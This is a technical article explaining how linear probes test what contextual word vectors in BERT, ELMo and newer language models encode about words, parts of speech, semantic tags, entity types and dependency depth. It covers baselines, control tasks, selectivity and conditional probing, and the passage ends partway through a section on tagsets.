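# Testing what contextual word vectors encode with five kinds of label: words, parts of speech, semantic tags, entity types and dependency depth

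## The five labels and how a probe reads them

A contextual word vector is a list of numbers that a language model computes for one word in one sentence. The numbers change when the same word appears in a different sentence. Models that compute these vectors became dominant in most of language processing from 2018 onwards. They did well at tasks that seem to need grammar, even though nobody had written any grammar into them, so researchers wanted to know what information the vectors encode.

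One way to test what word vectors encode is to use labels from linguists. Researchers take sentences in which annotators have marked, say, the nouns and verbs, run them through a model, and train a very small classifier, called a probe, to recover the labels from the vectors alone. If the probe also labels new sentences correctly, the vectors contain information that tracks the labels.

Five kinds of label recur in this work:

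- the word itself;
- its part of speech;
- its semantic tag, which describes what the word contributes to meaning;
- its entity type, which records whether the word belongs to the name of a person, a place or an organisation;
- its depth in the dependency tree, a diagram of which word hangs from which.

Most of the founding experiments date from 2018 to 2021 and concern Google's BERT and its contemporaries. BERT is small and old by the standards of 2026, but researchers still use the method. *Towards Transparent AI* (Palikhe, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of ways to explain language models, describes the same procedure of freezing a model, collecting its vectors and training lightweight classifiers on them.

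### Vectors, layers and hidden words

Older methods gave each word one static vector. GloVe, a widely used set of such vectors, has a single entry for each word type (distinct word form), however many tokens (single occurrences) of it a text contains. Devlin's slides on *BERT* give the example of "bank", which has the same static vector in "open a bank account" and "on the river bank". A contextual model computes a different vector in each phrase because each word's vector is a function of the entire input, a definition given in *Linguistic Knowledge and Transferability of Contextual Representations* (Liu, Gardner and colleagues, 2019).

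Context enters the vectors layer by layer. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) describes two models. The smaller has 12 layers and 768 numbers in every vector, and the larger has 24 layers and 1,024 numbers. The input embedding, or layer 0, comes before the first layer. It is the sum of three learned vectors, one for the piece of text, one for its position, and one for which of two text segments it belongs to. Layer 0 contains no information about the neighbouring words. Each later layer computes a new vector for every position by mixing in information from the other positions, so from layer 1 on the vector for "bank" can reflect "river". Each token therefore has thirteen vectors in the smaller model, and a researcher can probe each of them separately.

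BERT computes a word's vector using context from both sides, while the GPT and LLaMA families, which Palikhe and colleagues class as decoder-only models, use only context to the left. This matters for any label that depends on later words. In "the Paris market", a left-to-right model computes the vector for "Paris" without using "market", so the vector can't reflect that "Paris" modifies a noun here.

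BERT's training used no linguistic labels at all. Devlin and colleagues took about 3.3 billion words of text from books and English Wikipedia and had the model fill gaps. The training software picks 15% of the pieces of text at random. It replaces 80% of the picked pieces with a special mask symbol and 10% with a random piece, and it leaves the remaining 10% as they were. The model's final vector at each picked position then goes into a classifier over the whole vocabulary, and training adjusts all of the model's 110 million parameters so that the original piece becomes more probable. (A second training task, judging whether one stretch of text really followed another, ran alongside.)

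Suppose the software hides the word "market" in "Anna said the Paris market closed". "Office" and "museum" would also fit the gap, but "quickly" and "of" would not. A vector that encoded "singular noun, probably a place or an institution" would help the model rank the candidates, so there is some reason to expect that gap-filling alone pushes a model towards linguists' categories. That expectation needs testing, because a model could instead rank the candidates using many narrower regularities that match no category in any grammar book.

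Devlin and colleagues left 10% of the pieces unchanged because the mask symbol never appears when the model is later used. This also helps probing, because the model cannot ignore positions where a word is visible if it may have to predict the word there too. Most probing studies read the unmasked vectors at these positions. A few hide the word first and read the masked vector at the gap, which can behave quite differently.

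BERT splits text into pieces from a vocabulary of 30,000, so a less common word such as "refinanced" may enter the model as "re", "finance" and "d". Each piece has its own vector, but the linguist's label belongs to the whole word. Studies have handled this in three ways. Devlin and colleagues used the vector of the first piece when they tagged names, and Liu and colleagues used the vector of the last piece. Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, averaged the vectors of the pieces and said that their results are therefore a lower bound on what BERT can do.

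The choice probably matters little in the upper layers, where each piece's vector already contains information from the other pieces. It matters more at layer 0. The last piece of "refinanced" might be just "d", which is a fair clue to the past tense but almost no help in identifying the word. Small differences between studies at the lowest layer may be due only to this choice.

### One sentence, five labels

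Here is the example sentence again, with all five labels on every word.

| Word | Part of speech | Semantic tag | Entity tag | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | NNP (proper noun) | PER (person) | B-PER | 1 |
| said | VBD (past-tense verb) | EPS (event, simple past) | O | 0 |
| the | DT (determiner) | DEF (definite) | O | 3 |
| Paris | NNP (proper noun) | GPE (geo-political entity) | B-LOC | 3 |
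| market | NN (singular noun) | CON (concept) | O | 2 |
| closed | VBD (past-tense verb) | EPS (event, simple past) | O | 1 |

The first column is already a label. A probe for word identity has to tell from a vector which word it came from.

The part-of-speech labels are the 45 tags of the Penn Treebank, a collection of English text that annotators tagged and parsed by hand. The semantic tags come from the 73 that Abzianidze and Bos list in *Towards Universal Semantic Tagging* (2017). They designed the set because a single part of speech can cover words that affect a sentence's meaning in quite different ways. For example, "the", "every" and "no" are all determiners in the Penn Treebank, but the semantic tags mark "the" as definite, "every" as universal and "no" as negation.

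The entity tags follow the BIO scheme, which marks a word as beginning a name (B), continuing one (I) or outside any name (O). Both names in the example are one word long, so no I appears. If Anna had spoken of the New York market, "New" would be tagged B-LOC and "York" I-LOC. The categories after the hyphen vary between corpora. The table uses those of CoNLL-2003, a standard set of news text with marked names. OntoNotes, a larger corpus, classes Paris as a geo-political entity, much as the semantic tags do.

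Hewitt and Manning define a word's depth as the number of links between it and the root of the tree. "Said" is the main verb, so it is the root and has depth 0. "Anna" is its subject, and "closed" heads the clause that tells what she said, so both have depth 1. "Market" is the subject of "closed" and has depth 2. "The" and "Paris" both attach to "market" and have depth 3.

The rows show that the labels group words differently. "Anna" and "Paris" share a part of speech but no other label. "Said" and "closed" have the same part of speech, semantic tag and entity tag, and only depth distinguishes the main verb from the embedded one. "Anna" and "closed" have only their depth in common.

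Some of these labels hardly depend on the sentence. "The" is a determiner almost everywhere it occurs. But "closed" is an adjective in "the closed market", where its semantic tag would change to that of a plain attribute like "open". "Paris" would have a different entity type if it were a woman's first name. Even the depth of "the" varies between sentences, because it depends on its noun's position in the dependency tree. How to interpret almost every probing score depends on how much of the label comes from the word itself and how much comes only from context.

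### The linear probe

The usual probe is about the simplest classifier there is. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, write it as

softmax(A**h** + b)

where **h** is the vector of one word token, A is a table of weights with one row per label, and b holds one extra number per label. For part-of-speech tags on the smaller BERT, A has 45 rows of 768 weights. Take the vector for "closed". The probe multiplies each of its 768 numbers by the matching weight in the row for past-tense verbs, adds up the products, and adds that label's number from b. The result is a score for "past-tense verb". It does the same for the other 44 labels. The softmax then turns the scores s₁ to s₄₅ into probabilities that sum to 1:

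p_j = exp(s_j) / (exp(s₁) + … + exp(s₄₅))

and the label with the highest probability is the probe's answer.

Training changes only the values in A and b. The model stays frozen, so whatever the probe finds was in the vectors before the labels were introduced. The probe here has 34,605 parameters, about 0.03% as many as BERT. Hewitt and Liang trained their probes on just under 40,000 Penn Treebank sentences, using vectors from ELMo, a contextual model slightly older than BERT, and scored them on sentences outside the training set.

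A linear probe separates labels with flat boundaries. The boundary between two labels, such as past-tense verb and adjective, is the sheet of points in the 768-dimensional space where their scores are equal. The probe therefore can't tell two classes apart if their regions are too curved or scattered for flat boundaries to separate. The same probe works for the other labels once A has the right number of rows. Depth fits this method less well because a classifier treats 2 and 3 as no more alike than 2 and 9, so Hewitt and Manning fitted depth as a number instead.

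Liu and colleagues give the standard reason for using a weak probe, which is that it shows what one can *easily* extract from the vectors. Hewitt and Liang point out that as long as the vectors lose no information about the sentence, a powerful enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from them. Plain text is also a lossless encoding, and a parser is a probe that reads sentence structure from it, but this doesn't mean the letters encode the parse in any interesting sense.

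A linear probe's weakness makes its failures hard to interpret. When it does badly, either the vector lacks the information or the probe lacks the capacity to extract it, and we can't tell which from the score alone. Liu and colleagues found an example in a task outside the five, spotting grammatical errors from ELMo vectors. The linear probe scored 29.37 and a probe with one hidden layer of 1,024 units scored 47.45, so the vectors held much of the information in a form the linear probe could not extract. Using only linear probes also reduces but does not remove the opposite risk, that a probe does well by learning the labels itself, since even a linear probe can memorise many individual words. Hewitt and Liang measured this memorisation with control tasks, which give every word type a random label.

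### What to hold a score against

A probe's score should be compared with two baselines other than random guessing. With 45 possible tags, random guessing would be right about 2% of the time, so a score of 90% looks excellent beside it.

The most-frequent-tag baseline uses no vectors. It assigns each word the label that word had most often in the training data. Bjerva, Plank and Bos (2016), in *Semantic Tagging with Deep Residual Networks*, specify that words unseen in training get the most common label overall. They found that the baseline is right 85.06% of the time on English parts of speech, with a coarser set of 17 tags, and 84.64% of the time on semantic tags. The semantic-tag figure comes from a "silver" corpus, in which a rule-based program assigned the tags and people corrected some of them afterwards. On a small test set with fully hand-checked tags, the baseline drops to 77.39%,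 so the word alone still predicts most labels.

The other comparison is a linear probe on context-free vectors. It asks how much the sentence adds, with the type of probe held fixed. Liu and colleagues ran the same probe on GloVe and on every layer of BERT:

- On the 45 Penn Treebank tags, GloVe gave 90.49 and the best layer of the smaller BERT 96.95.
- On semantic tags the figures were 80.92 and 93.72.
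- On entity types they were 53.22 and 82.71.

Context removes roughly two thirds of the errors on the first two. Entity types gain by far the most points, starting from a much lower score.

The two baselines are not interchangeable. On semantic tags, the GloVe probe scores 80.92, below the lookup table's 84.64, even though Liu and colleagues took their data from Bjerva and colleagues. This is probably because the table can store a separate answer for each of many thousands of words, while a linear probe has only 300 dimensions in which to separate the tags and gets some common words wrong. A contextual model that beat GloVe by three points on this task would still score below the table, so it would not have shown that it encodes anything beyond a word list. BERT beats both baselines comfortably here, but it is worth comparing each model with both.

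BERT's layer 0 also provides a context-free baseline. At that layer, the probe of Liu and colleagues scored 89.99 on parts of speech, 82.25 on semantic tags and 53.50 on entity types, all within a point and a half of GloVe. Because the two sets of vectors differ in size and origin, this agreement suggests that scores at this level reflect what a linear probe can get from words in isolation. The layer-0 figures may be slightly low because Liu and colleagues kept only the last piece of each split word. Any gain over the layer-0 scores has to come from later layers.

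### Why these five

Nothing in linguistics singles out this set. It came together largely because of what was on the shelf.

Training a probe takes thousands of labelled sentences, and these already existed for all five labels. The Penn Treebank provides the words, the parts of speech and the dependency depths, which software can compute after converting the treebank's phrase-structure trees into dependency trees. The semantic tags were available in a corpus of 1.4 million words. Annotators had been labelling names by entity type for years, because companies and governments wanted to extract people and places from text.

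The five kinds of label also share a format. Each token gets exactly one label, so the same probe design works for all five and the results can be compared side by side. Many linguistic facts do not fit this format. Whether "she" refers to Anna, for example, is a fact about two words, and Liu and colleagues had to give their probe pairs of vectors to test such facts. Dependency depth fits only because it leaves out most of the tree. It records that "the" and "Paris" are both three links down, but not that they attach to the same noun.

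The labels range from the form of the word through grammar and meaning to the structure of the whole sentence, which makes them useful for studying a model on several levels at once. *Emergence of Separable Manifolds in Deep Language Representations* (2020) used all five this way, measuring how cleanly the classes separate at each layer of BERT and similar models.

A master's thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, from the same year and research group, shows how loose the convention is. *Structure and geometry in sequence-processing neural networks* (Del Río Fernández, 2020) also tests BERT for five "linguistic abstractions", four of which match those in the 2020 paper. In place of entity types, the thesis uses the categories of combinatory categorial grammar, which describe what a word needs around it to make a sentence. In the example, "closed" needs a noun phrase on its left,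 and "said" also needs a clause on its right. A sequence of such categories nearly determines the parse. Three of the five labels in the thesis therefore concern syntax, while the set with entity types leans towards meaning and knowledge of the world, since grammar doesn't determine that Paris is a place. A general conclusion about how BERT treats "linguistic structure" could therefore depend on which fifth label the researcher chose.

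Researchers hoped this range of labels would show whether a model builds higher-level structure out of lower-level structure. Older language software did so by design. A tagger assigned parts of speech, a parser used the tags to build a tree, and another program used the tree to work out the meaning. Abzianidze and Bos still describe part-of-speech tagging as a natural first step for parsing. BERT's designers did not assign such tasks to its layers. If BERT had still learned a similar sequence, word identity should be easiest to read near the bottom layer, parts of speech a little higher, and the labels that depend on structure and meaning higher still. If it had not, the labels might become readable all at once or in a different order.

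The prediction is vague because there is no agreed order among the higher-level labels. The old software parsed a sentence before interpreting it, which would place dependency depth below semantic tags. Ranking labels by how much of the sentence they depend on would place depth last, because counting the links requires the whole tree, while many semantic tags can be determined from the word alone. Even a clear order would show only that some labels become readable after others. A probe that reads one layer at a time cannot directly test whether later layers use the information in earlier ones.

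## Word identity: a label in itself and an explanation for the others

Word identity is the only one of the five labels that needs no annotator. The fifth word of "Anna said the Paris market closed" is "market", and a probe for word identity has to predict this from the word's vector alone. The task is trivial at layer 0, because subtracting the position and segment vectors from the input embedding leaves the row for "market" in BERT's embedding table, and anyone with the table can match that row to the word.

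From layer 1 on, only experiments can show how well a probe can still recover the original word. This matters for the other four labels too, because a probe that can identify "market" can usually predict that it is a noun, even if the vector contains nothing about nouns in general.

### Reading the word back

In principle, the word stays recoverable. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that transformer language models, the family that includes GPT and Llama, do not turn two different texts into the same sequence of vectors. They ran billions of checks for such collisions on six models and found none. They also wrote an algorithm that rebuilds the exact input text from the vectors. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) points out that the problem therefore has exactly one right answer, and that the difficulty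 is computing it efficiently.

So when a word-identity probe gets worse in deeper layers, this shows that the word has become harder for that kind of probe to read, not that the model has destroyed it. The proof also concerns all the vectors of a text taken together, so information could still move from one position to another.

The size of the label set is a practical problem. With BERT's vocabulary, a standard linear probe would need 30,000 rows of 768 weights, or 23 million parameters, about a fifth as many as BERT itself. Researchers have therefore made the task smaller in various ways, and the choice greatly affects the score.

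Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, trained a linear map from BERT's vector at a given layer back to the input embedding at the same position. They then checked which input embedding lay closest to the result, but they compared it only with those in the same text, 58 on average. At the last layer the map still picked the right one 93% of the time. The input embeddings include the position, so some of these hits may come from recovering where the word stood and not which word it was. (Brunner and colleagues think this unlikely to explain much, because other work had found that BERT drops most position information after layer 3.)

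Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, set a harder task. Their probe has to pick the lexeme, the dictionary form that "walk" and "walked" share, from all the lexemes in the data. On the last layer of the smaller BERT it is right 50.7% of the time. Both figures describe the top of the same model, but they could support opposite conclusions about whether BERT keeps word identity, so a summary should also state which alternatives the probe had to choose among.

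A word can be recoverable from a vector without making up most of it. Brunner and colleagues measured how strongly each vector responds to small changes in each input embedding. The word's own embedding accounts for a median of 30.6% of the total response after layer 1 and 10.7% after the last layer. In the last two layers, another word influences the vector more than the word itself does at 30% of positions. A small share is evidently enough to identify the word, at least against 57 other candidates.

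### What training does to the word

In an early study, *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, Zhang and Bowman (2018) tested LSTMs, an older kind of network that processes a sentence one word at a time. They trained some to translate, some to predict the next word, some to predict neighbouring sentences and some to reproduce their input, and they left one with its random initial weights. They then used a probe to predict, from the vector at one word, which word appeared some steps earlier or later, choosing among about 1,000 words of medium frequency. Surprisingly, the probe was more accurate with vectors from the untrained network than with those from any trained one.

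Random weights mix the words together without favouring any. Training changes the weights so that the vectors encode what the task needs, which often does not include the exact identity of a word two steps back.

In *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019) trained three six-layer transformers on the same text. One predicted the next word, one filled gaps as BERT does, and one translated. For the 1,000 most frequent words and word pieces, they collected 5 million vectors per layer, sorted them into 10,000 clusters, and estimated how much information a vector's cluster gives about its word. In the next-word model, this information falls steadily from the bottom layer to the top. In the translation model it falls much less, presumably because translating a word requires its exact identity. In the gap-filling model it falls at first, then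 recovers in the top two layers.

That recovery is possible because a single position can regain information about its word from the other positions, where context still indicates what the word is. The layer as a whole cannot regain lost information, since its only input is the output of the layer below.

Voita and colleagues then examined positions where the training software had swapped in a random word. Suppose "banana" replaces "market". From lower to higher layers, the vector gradually loses information about "banana" and gains information about "market". So at the top of a gap-filling model, a probe that outputs "market" is largely detecting the model's prediction. At ordinary positions, the prediction and the input are the same word, so a probe's score can't distinguish between them.

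Voita and colleagues found the same pattern with a different measure. They took words that are easy to confuse, such as "is", "are", "was" and "were", and checked whether the vectors nearest to an occurrence of "is" also came from occurrences of "is". In the upper layers of the next-word and translation models, the vectors for these different words mix together, while in the gap-filling model they separate again.

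### The word in newer models

Li and Subramani extended the measurements to 25 models released up to 2024, most of them left-to-right. The table shows the percentage of English lexemes that a linear probe identifies correctly at five depths in five of these models.

| Model | Bottom | 25% | 50% | 75% | Top |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 85.8 | 77.3 | 66.5 | 56.4 | 50.7 |
| GPT-2 XL | 90.6 | 82.7 | 73.7 | 69.0 | 60.9 |
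| Gemma 2 2B | 94.4 | 81.7 | 69.4 | 79.2 | 72.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 91.6 | 95.2 | 76.9 | 80.8 | 78.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.4 | 79.4 | 79.6 | 81.6 | 74.9 |

Even at layer 0, the scores are below 100%. This is consistent with the claim that layer 0 identifies the word, because the probe has no access to the embedding table and must learn each lexeme from examples. Rare lexemes account for most of its errors. Li and Subramani also kept only the vector of the last piece when the model splits a word.

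They summarise the trend as a decline with depth, which holds for every model in the table when we compare the bottom layer with the top. The newer models decline less than BERT and GPT-2. That difference alone may not mean much, because Llama's vectors contain over five times as many numbers as BERT's, which makes it easier for a linear probe to separate thousands of lexemes.

Lexeme scores fall steadily from the bottom layer to the top in BERT and GPT-2, while in Gemma, Qwen and Llama they are higher at three quarters of the depth than at the middle. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, found the same pattern in Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 with a probe for the exact token. Their probe applies a linear map to the vector and then picks the closest row in the model's own embedding table, so it chooses among the whole vocabulary.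 It does well in the early layers and worst around the middle, then partly recovers before getting worse again near the end.

Neither pattern quite fits what Voita and colleagues saw in 2019. Their next-word model had no upturn, and their gap-filling model had one that BERT doesn't show in the lexeme scores. The difference may come from what each study measured. Voita and colleagues looked only at frequent words, which form clusters easily, while Li and Subramani's probe was also applied to many rare ones. The safest generalisation is that a word's identity is easiest to read in the layers near the bottom.

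A word can strongly affect a vector even when a probe has difficulty identifying it. Rizwan and colleagues took a sentence about a motorcycle parked inside a building, a paraphrase with different wording, and a near-copy in which the motorcycle is outside. They checked whether the model's sentence vectors placed the original closer to the paraphrase than to the near-copy. These vectors represent whole sentences and are mostly averages over word vectors, so the comparison with word-level probes is indirect. Shared words often made the near-copy closer, most often in the middle layers, where the probe was worst at identifying words. A low score for word identity is therefore poor evidence that a layer encodes meanings instead of words.

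Models can even build up a word's identity when layer 0 lacks it. *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (2026) tests models on text split into single characters, so that no input embedding represents the whole word. Yet when vectors from later layers are compared with the embedding table, the usual whole-word entries are among the best matches. The best layer's recovery score ranges from 51.1 to 96.8 across models and datasets. In these cases the model computes the word's identity from the input, much as it might compute a part of speech.

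### Guessing the label from the word

If a probe can identify each word from its vector, it can learn the word's usual tag during training, just as the most-frequent-tag baseline does. It would then score well on vectors that encode only word identity.

Zhang and Bowman encountered this with their untrained network. A probe trained on all the labelled sentences got 93.7% of Penn Treebank tags right from that network's vectors, against 96.9% for the best network trained to predict words. The untrained network had learned nothing about English, but the probe still beat the most-frequent-tag baseline of 89.9% by almost four points. Zhang and Bowman suspected that the probe was memorising combinations of words. If the vector for "closed" also encodes the previous word, "the", a probe with enough examples can learn that "closed" is an adjective in that pair.

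They tested the suspicion by training the probe on only 1% of the labelled sentences, about 400. Accuracy on the untrained network fell to 74.5%, well below the baseline, which had dropped to 81.8%. On the trained network it was still 94.8%. Memorising needs many examples, so a probe that does well with 400 sentences must be relying on something in the vectors that many words share. The probe also recovered neighbouring words less accurately from trained networks than from untrained ones, but tags more accurately, so memorising neighbours can't explain the trained networks' lead.

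### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang wanted a direct measure of how well a probe can memorise. They built an artificial task that can be solved in no other way. For parts of speech the construction goes like this:

1. List every word type in the corpus.
2. For each type, draw a number from 1 to 45 at random, independently of all the others. The draw follows the real frequencies of the 45 tags, so common tags and common numbers are about equally common.
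3. Label every token with the number of its type, whatever the sentence.
4. Train the same kind of probe on these labels, using the same vectors, and score it on new sentences.

For example, "said" might get the number 12 and "closed" the number 31. "Closed" keeps its 31 in "the closed market", even though its real part-of-speech tag would change from verb to adjective. Grammar doesn't help the probe, because two past-tense verbs are no more likely to share a number than a verb and a comma. The probe has to identify each word and have memorised its number. Even a probe that memorised every number in training can't reach 100% accuracy, because some words in the new sentences never occurred in training and it can only guess their numbers.

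Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the control task

On the first contextual layer of ELMo, a linear probe scored 97.2 on real tags and 71.2 on random numbers, for a selectivity of 26.0. A multilayer probe, which has a hidden layer of 1,000 units between the vector and the labels, scored 97.3 and 92.8, for a selectivity of 4.5. The hidden layer raised the score on real tags by 0.1 points and the score on random numbers, which reflects the probe's ability to memorise, by 21.6 points.

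The linear probe's score of 71.2 is also high, given that the probe has only one row of weights for each of the 45 numbers and the words that share a number have nothing else in common. It probably scores this well because a few hundred common words make up most of any text.

A high control score shows that the probe could have memorised words and their labels on the real task, but not that it did. The multilayer probe's score of 97.3 may come from grammatical information in the vectors, a memorised word list, or both, and because its selectivity is low, we can't tell which from the score. This ambiguity is the main reason to prefer the linear probe when both probes do equally well on the real labels.

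The errors of the two probes give some idea of what the additional capacity does. Hewitt and Liang found that the multilayer probe was better at telling adjectives from nouns in phrases like "rental equipment" but worse at tagging singular names that end in -s. In "Environmental Systems Co.", it often tagged "Systems" as a plural proper noun, while the linear probe more often gave the correct singular tag. They suggest that the larger probe detects signs of a plural and signs of a name separately, then combines them into a category that the vectors themselves may not contain.

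They also looked for ways to make probes more selective. Dropout, the standard method at the time, randomly blanks out part of the input during training. It barely changed the multilayer probe's selectivity, which went from 4.5 to 4.1. Shrinking the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 worked much better, raising selectivity to 16.6 while accuracy on real tags stayed at 97.2. A similar restriction raised the linear probe's selectivity to 33.0. A probe evidently needs very little capacity to predict parts of speech, far less than a typical probe has.

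Control tasks also work when the labels don't come from a fixed list. To make a control for the task of finding the word that each word depends on, Hewitt and Liang randomly assigned each word type one of three rules: attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last. The simplest probe scored 89.0 on the real task and 82.4 on the control. A multilayer probe did slightly better on the control than on the real task, scoring 93.0 and 92.3.

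### Comparing layers

Several studies before 2019 had found that parts of speech are easier to read from ELMo's first contextual layer than from its second, and concluded that the first layer represents them better. Hewitt and Liang repeated the comparison with a linear probe, adding the control task and an untrained network that randomly mixes ELMo's context-free word vectors.

| Vectors | Real tags | Random numbers | Selectivity |
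|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
| ELMo, first contextual layer | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, second contextual layer | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

A probe on the second layer is 0.6 points less accurate than one on the first, but 5.4 points more selective. Individual words are harder to recognise from the second layer, but a probe there still gets nearly all the tags right. Accuracy alone can't distinguish between two explanations for the first layer's small lead. The first layer may encode parts of speech better, or both layers may encode them about equally well and the probe on the first may do better because it can also use the word's identity.

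The untrained network's part-of-speech accuracy is only 0.3 points below the second layer's, but the word is much easier to identify from the untrained network's vectors. The small gap in accuracy therefore doesn't show that ELMo's training put almost nothing about parts of speech into the second layer.

This problem affects any label that the word helps to predict. Word identity is usually easiest to recover from a model's lower layers, so it raises accuracy on these labels most there and less in higher layers. If accuracy peaks early and then declines, the decline might reflect only the loss of information about the word.

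The effect can be large in newer models. Li and Subramani also probed for inflection (features such as plural or past tense), which overlaps heavily with the Penn Treebank tags. In Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy alone barely distinguishes the bottom layer (91.2%) from the top (96.2%), while selectivity rises from 4.1 to 49.7. The probe learned random labels almost as well as real ones at the bottom, but got fewer than half of the random labels right at the top.

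Selectivity is much less informative when the label is the word itself. Li and Subramani also report it for lexemes and describe it as close to zero, although their detailed results for English mostly lie between 5 and 18 points. It should be small whatever the model does, because both the real task and the control task require recognising words. The main difference is that "walk" and "walked" share a lexeme but get separate random labels in the control task.

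### Does the control task measure the probe?

Hewitt and Liang reasoned that random labels can't be in the vectors, so only the probe can learn them. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) challenged this step in *Probing via Prompting*, which uses a method without a separate classifier. GPT-2, OpenAI's left-to-right model of 2019, receives the sentence followed by the word in question, and its prediction for the next symbol serves as the label. GPT-2's weights stay frozen. Training adjusts only a prefix of 200 artificial positions in front of the input, which steers the model towards the task.

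They compared this method with two ordinary probes, on both the trained GPT-2 and a copy with random weights. All figures are accuracies in per cent except selectivity, which is given for the trained model.

| Method | Real tags, trained | Random labels, trained | Selectivity | Real tags, untrained | Random labels, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.28 | 74.48 | 19.80 | 13.14 | 7.66 |
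| Multilayer probe | 94.01 | 69.58 | 24.43 | 47.89 | 45.71 |
| Linear probe | 89.56 | 48.75 | 40.81 | 38.84 | 35.76 |

Prompting is the most faithful of the three methods when judged by the untrained model. It finds the most in the trained model and almost nothing in the untrained one, where always answering with the most common tag would already score 12.58%. However, it has the worst selectivity, and Li and colleagues conclude that the control task is at fault. If random labels tested only the probe, scores on them should be the same for any vectors, but all three methods score lower on them without the trained weights, with prompting falling from 74.48 to 7.66.

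They are right that a control score depends on both the probe and the vectors, so it would be a mistake to treat a probe's control accuracy on one model as a fixed property of the probe. This doesn't much weaken Hewitt and Liang's layer comparison, though, which relies on control accuracy changing with the vectors. They used the same linear probe on both ELMo layers and took the drop in control accuracy from 71.2 to 65.2 as a sign that the second layer makes words harder to recognise.

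Prompting's poor results on the untrained model are also weaker evidence in its favour than they look. The prefix works by steering the computations inside GPT-2, and with random weights there is nothing useful to steer. Prompting could therefore fail at every task on the untrained model, including memorising, and still memorise very well with a trained one. The score of 74.48 suggests that it does. Li and colleagues leave open why their method does so badly on the untrained model and so well on the trained one.

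### Giving the probe the word for free

One can give a probe the word and measure what the vector adds, instead of measuring how much the probe could gain from knowing the word. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) proposed this in *Conditional probing* to fix a flaw in the usual comparison, which subtracts the score on context-free vectors from the score on the model's vectors.

A layer could encode only whether a word has a tag other than its usual one. It would mark "closed" in "the closed market" as an exception, but it would hold no information on whether "Anna" is a noun or a verb. Most words have their usual tag, so a probe on context-free vectors would do far better than a probe on this layer alone. Subtracting the context-free probe's accuracy from the layer probe's would therefore give a negative number, even though the layer contains exactly the part of the answer that a word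 list lacks.

Conditional probing gives both probes the context-free vector B. One probe also gets the layer's vector **h**, joined to the end of B, and the other gets a row of zeros in its place:

gain = performance([B; **h**]) − performance([B; **0**])

The gain now measures only what the layer adds to B, and it does not fall when the layer leaves out information B already supplies. In the imaginary case the gain is clearly positive.

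Hewitt and colleagues express performance in bits. For each word they take −log₂ of the probability that the probe gave to the correct label, so a probability of one half gives 1 bit and a probability of one gives 0 bits. The average of these values under the best linear probe is the remaining uncertainty, and the gain is the uncertainty with B alone minus the uncertainty with B and **h** together. The restriction to linear probes is essential because without it BERT's vectors would have no advantage over any other lossless encoding, even one that gives each sentence an arbitrary serial number.

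For ELMo and detailed part-of-speech tags, ordinary subtraction gave 0.20 bits for the first contextual layer and 0.16 for the second, while conditional probing gave 0.21 and 0.20. Most of the first layer's lead had come from word identity, as Hewitt and Liang had suspected. The two layers are nearly tied under conditional probing, although the second layer's higher selectivity might have led one to expect it to score higher.

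The difference was clearer in RoBERTa, a later variant of BERT with twelve contextual layers. Under ordinary subtraction, part-of-speech information declined in the upper layers. When the word was supplied, only the information already available at layer 0 declined, and the rest persisted much deeper into the model. For entity types, supplying the word did not change the trend across layers, so the correction matters only for some labels.

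Conditional probing controls only for the word at the position in question, not its neighbours, and only as far as a linear probe can read that word from B. If the vector for "closed" contains the information that "the" came before it, a probe can still memorise the pair, and the gain will include this as if it were information about grammar. Cutting the labelled sentences to a few hundred, as Zhang and Bowman did, guards against this better. Minimum description length probing builds on the same idea by also measuring how much effort it takes to learn the labels.

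## Part-of-speech tags: grammar at the level of single words

A part of speech is a class of words that behave alike in sentences. *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), defines parts of speech by distribution, the range of neighbours a word can have, and by form, the endings it can take. In "his pacing to and fro became annoying", "pacing" counts as a noun because it follows "his", as "dog" or "market" could. School grammar often defines nouns as words for things and verbs as words for actions, which is unreliable, since a noun like "pacing" can name an action. A reader can also tell from its neighbours that "florb" is a noun in "the Paris florb closed", without knowing what it means.

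Santorini's (1990) *Part-of-Speech Tagging Guidelines for the Penn Treebank Project* gives annotators substitution tests for words that are hard to classify. In "a 50–3 victory", "50–3" is an adjective because "handy" could replace it. In "they won 50–3", it is an adverb because "handily" could replace it. "One" is a noun in "the only one of its kind" because the plural "ones" would also fit.

Part of speech counts as lower-level syntax because a tag describes one word but not its links to other words. Tags help narrow down a sentence's structure. Jurafsky and Martin note that English nouns tend to follow determiners and adjectives, and that verbs have dependency links to nouns. But one sequence of tags can fit several dependency trees. "Anna saw the man with the telescope" has the same tags whether Anna or the man has the telescope, but the tree is different.

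### Forty-five tags or seventeen

Marcus, Santorini and Marcinkiewicz described the Penn Treebank in 1993. They started from the 87 simple tags of the Brown Corpus, an older collection of American English, and cut them to 36 for words and 12 for punctuation and currency symbols. The usual count of 45 includes only nine of those 12. They dropped many distinctions that were already clear from the word itself or the parse tree. For example, the Brown Corpus has separate tags for the forms of "be", "do" and "have", while the Penn Treebank gives "is" the same tag as "sings".

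Universal Dependencies, a project that annotates many languages with one scheme, uses a smaller set. *Morphology*, its guideline on word classes, fixes the list at 17 tags for every language and puts details such as tense and number in separate features.

| Word | Penn tag | Universal tag |
|---|---|---|
| "closed" in "the market closed" | VBD (past-tense verb) | VERB |
| "reported" in "findings were reported" | VBN (past participle) | VERB |
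| "were" in "findings were reported" | VBD (past-tense verb) | AUX (auxiliary) |
| "because" | IN (preposition or conjunction) | SCONJ (subordinating conjunction) |
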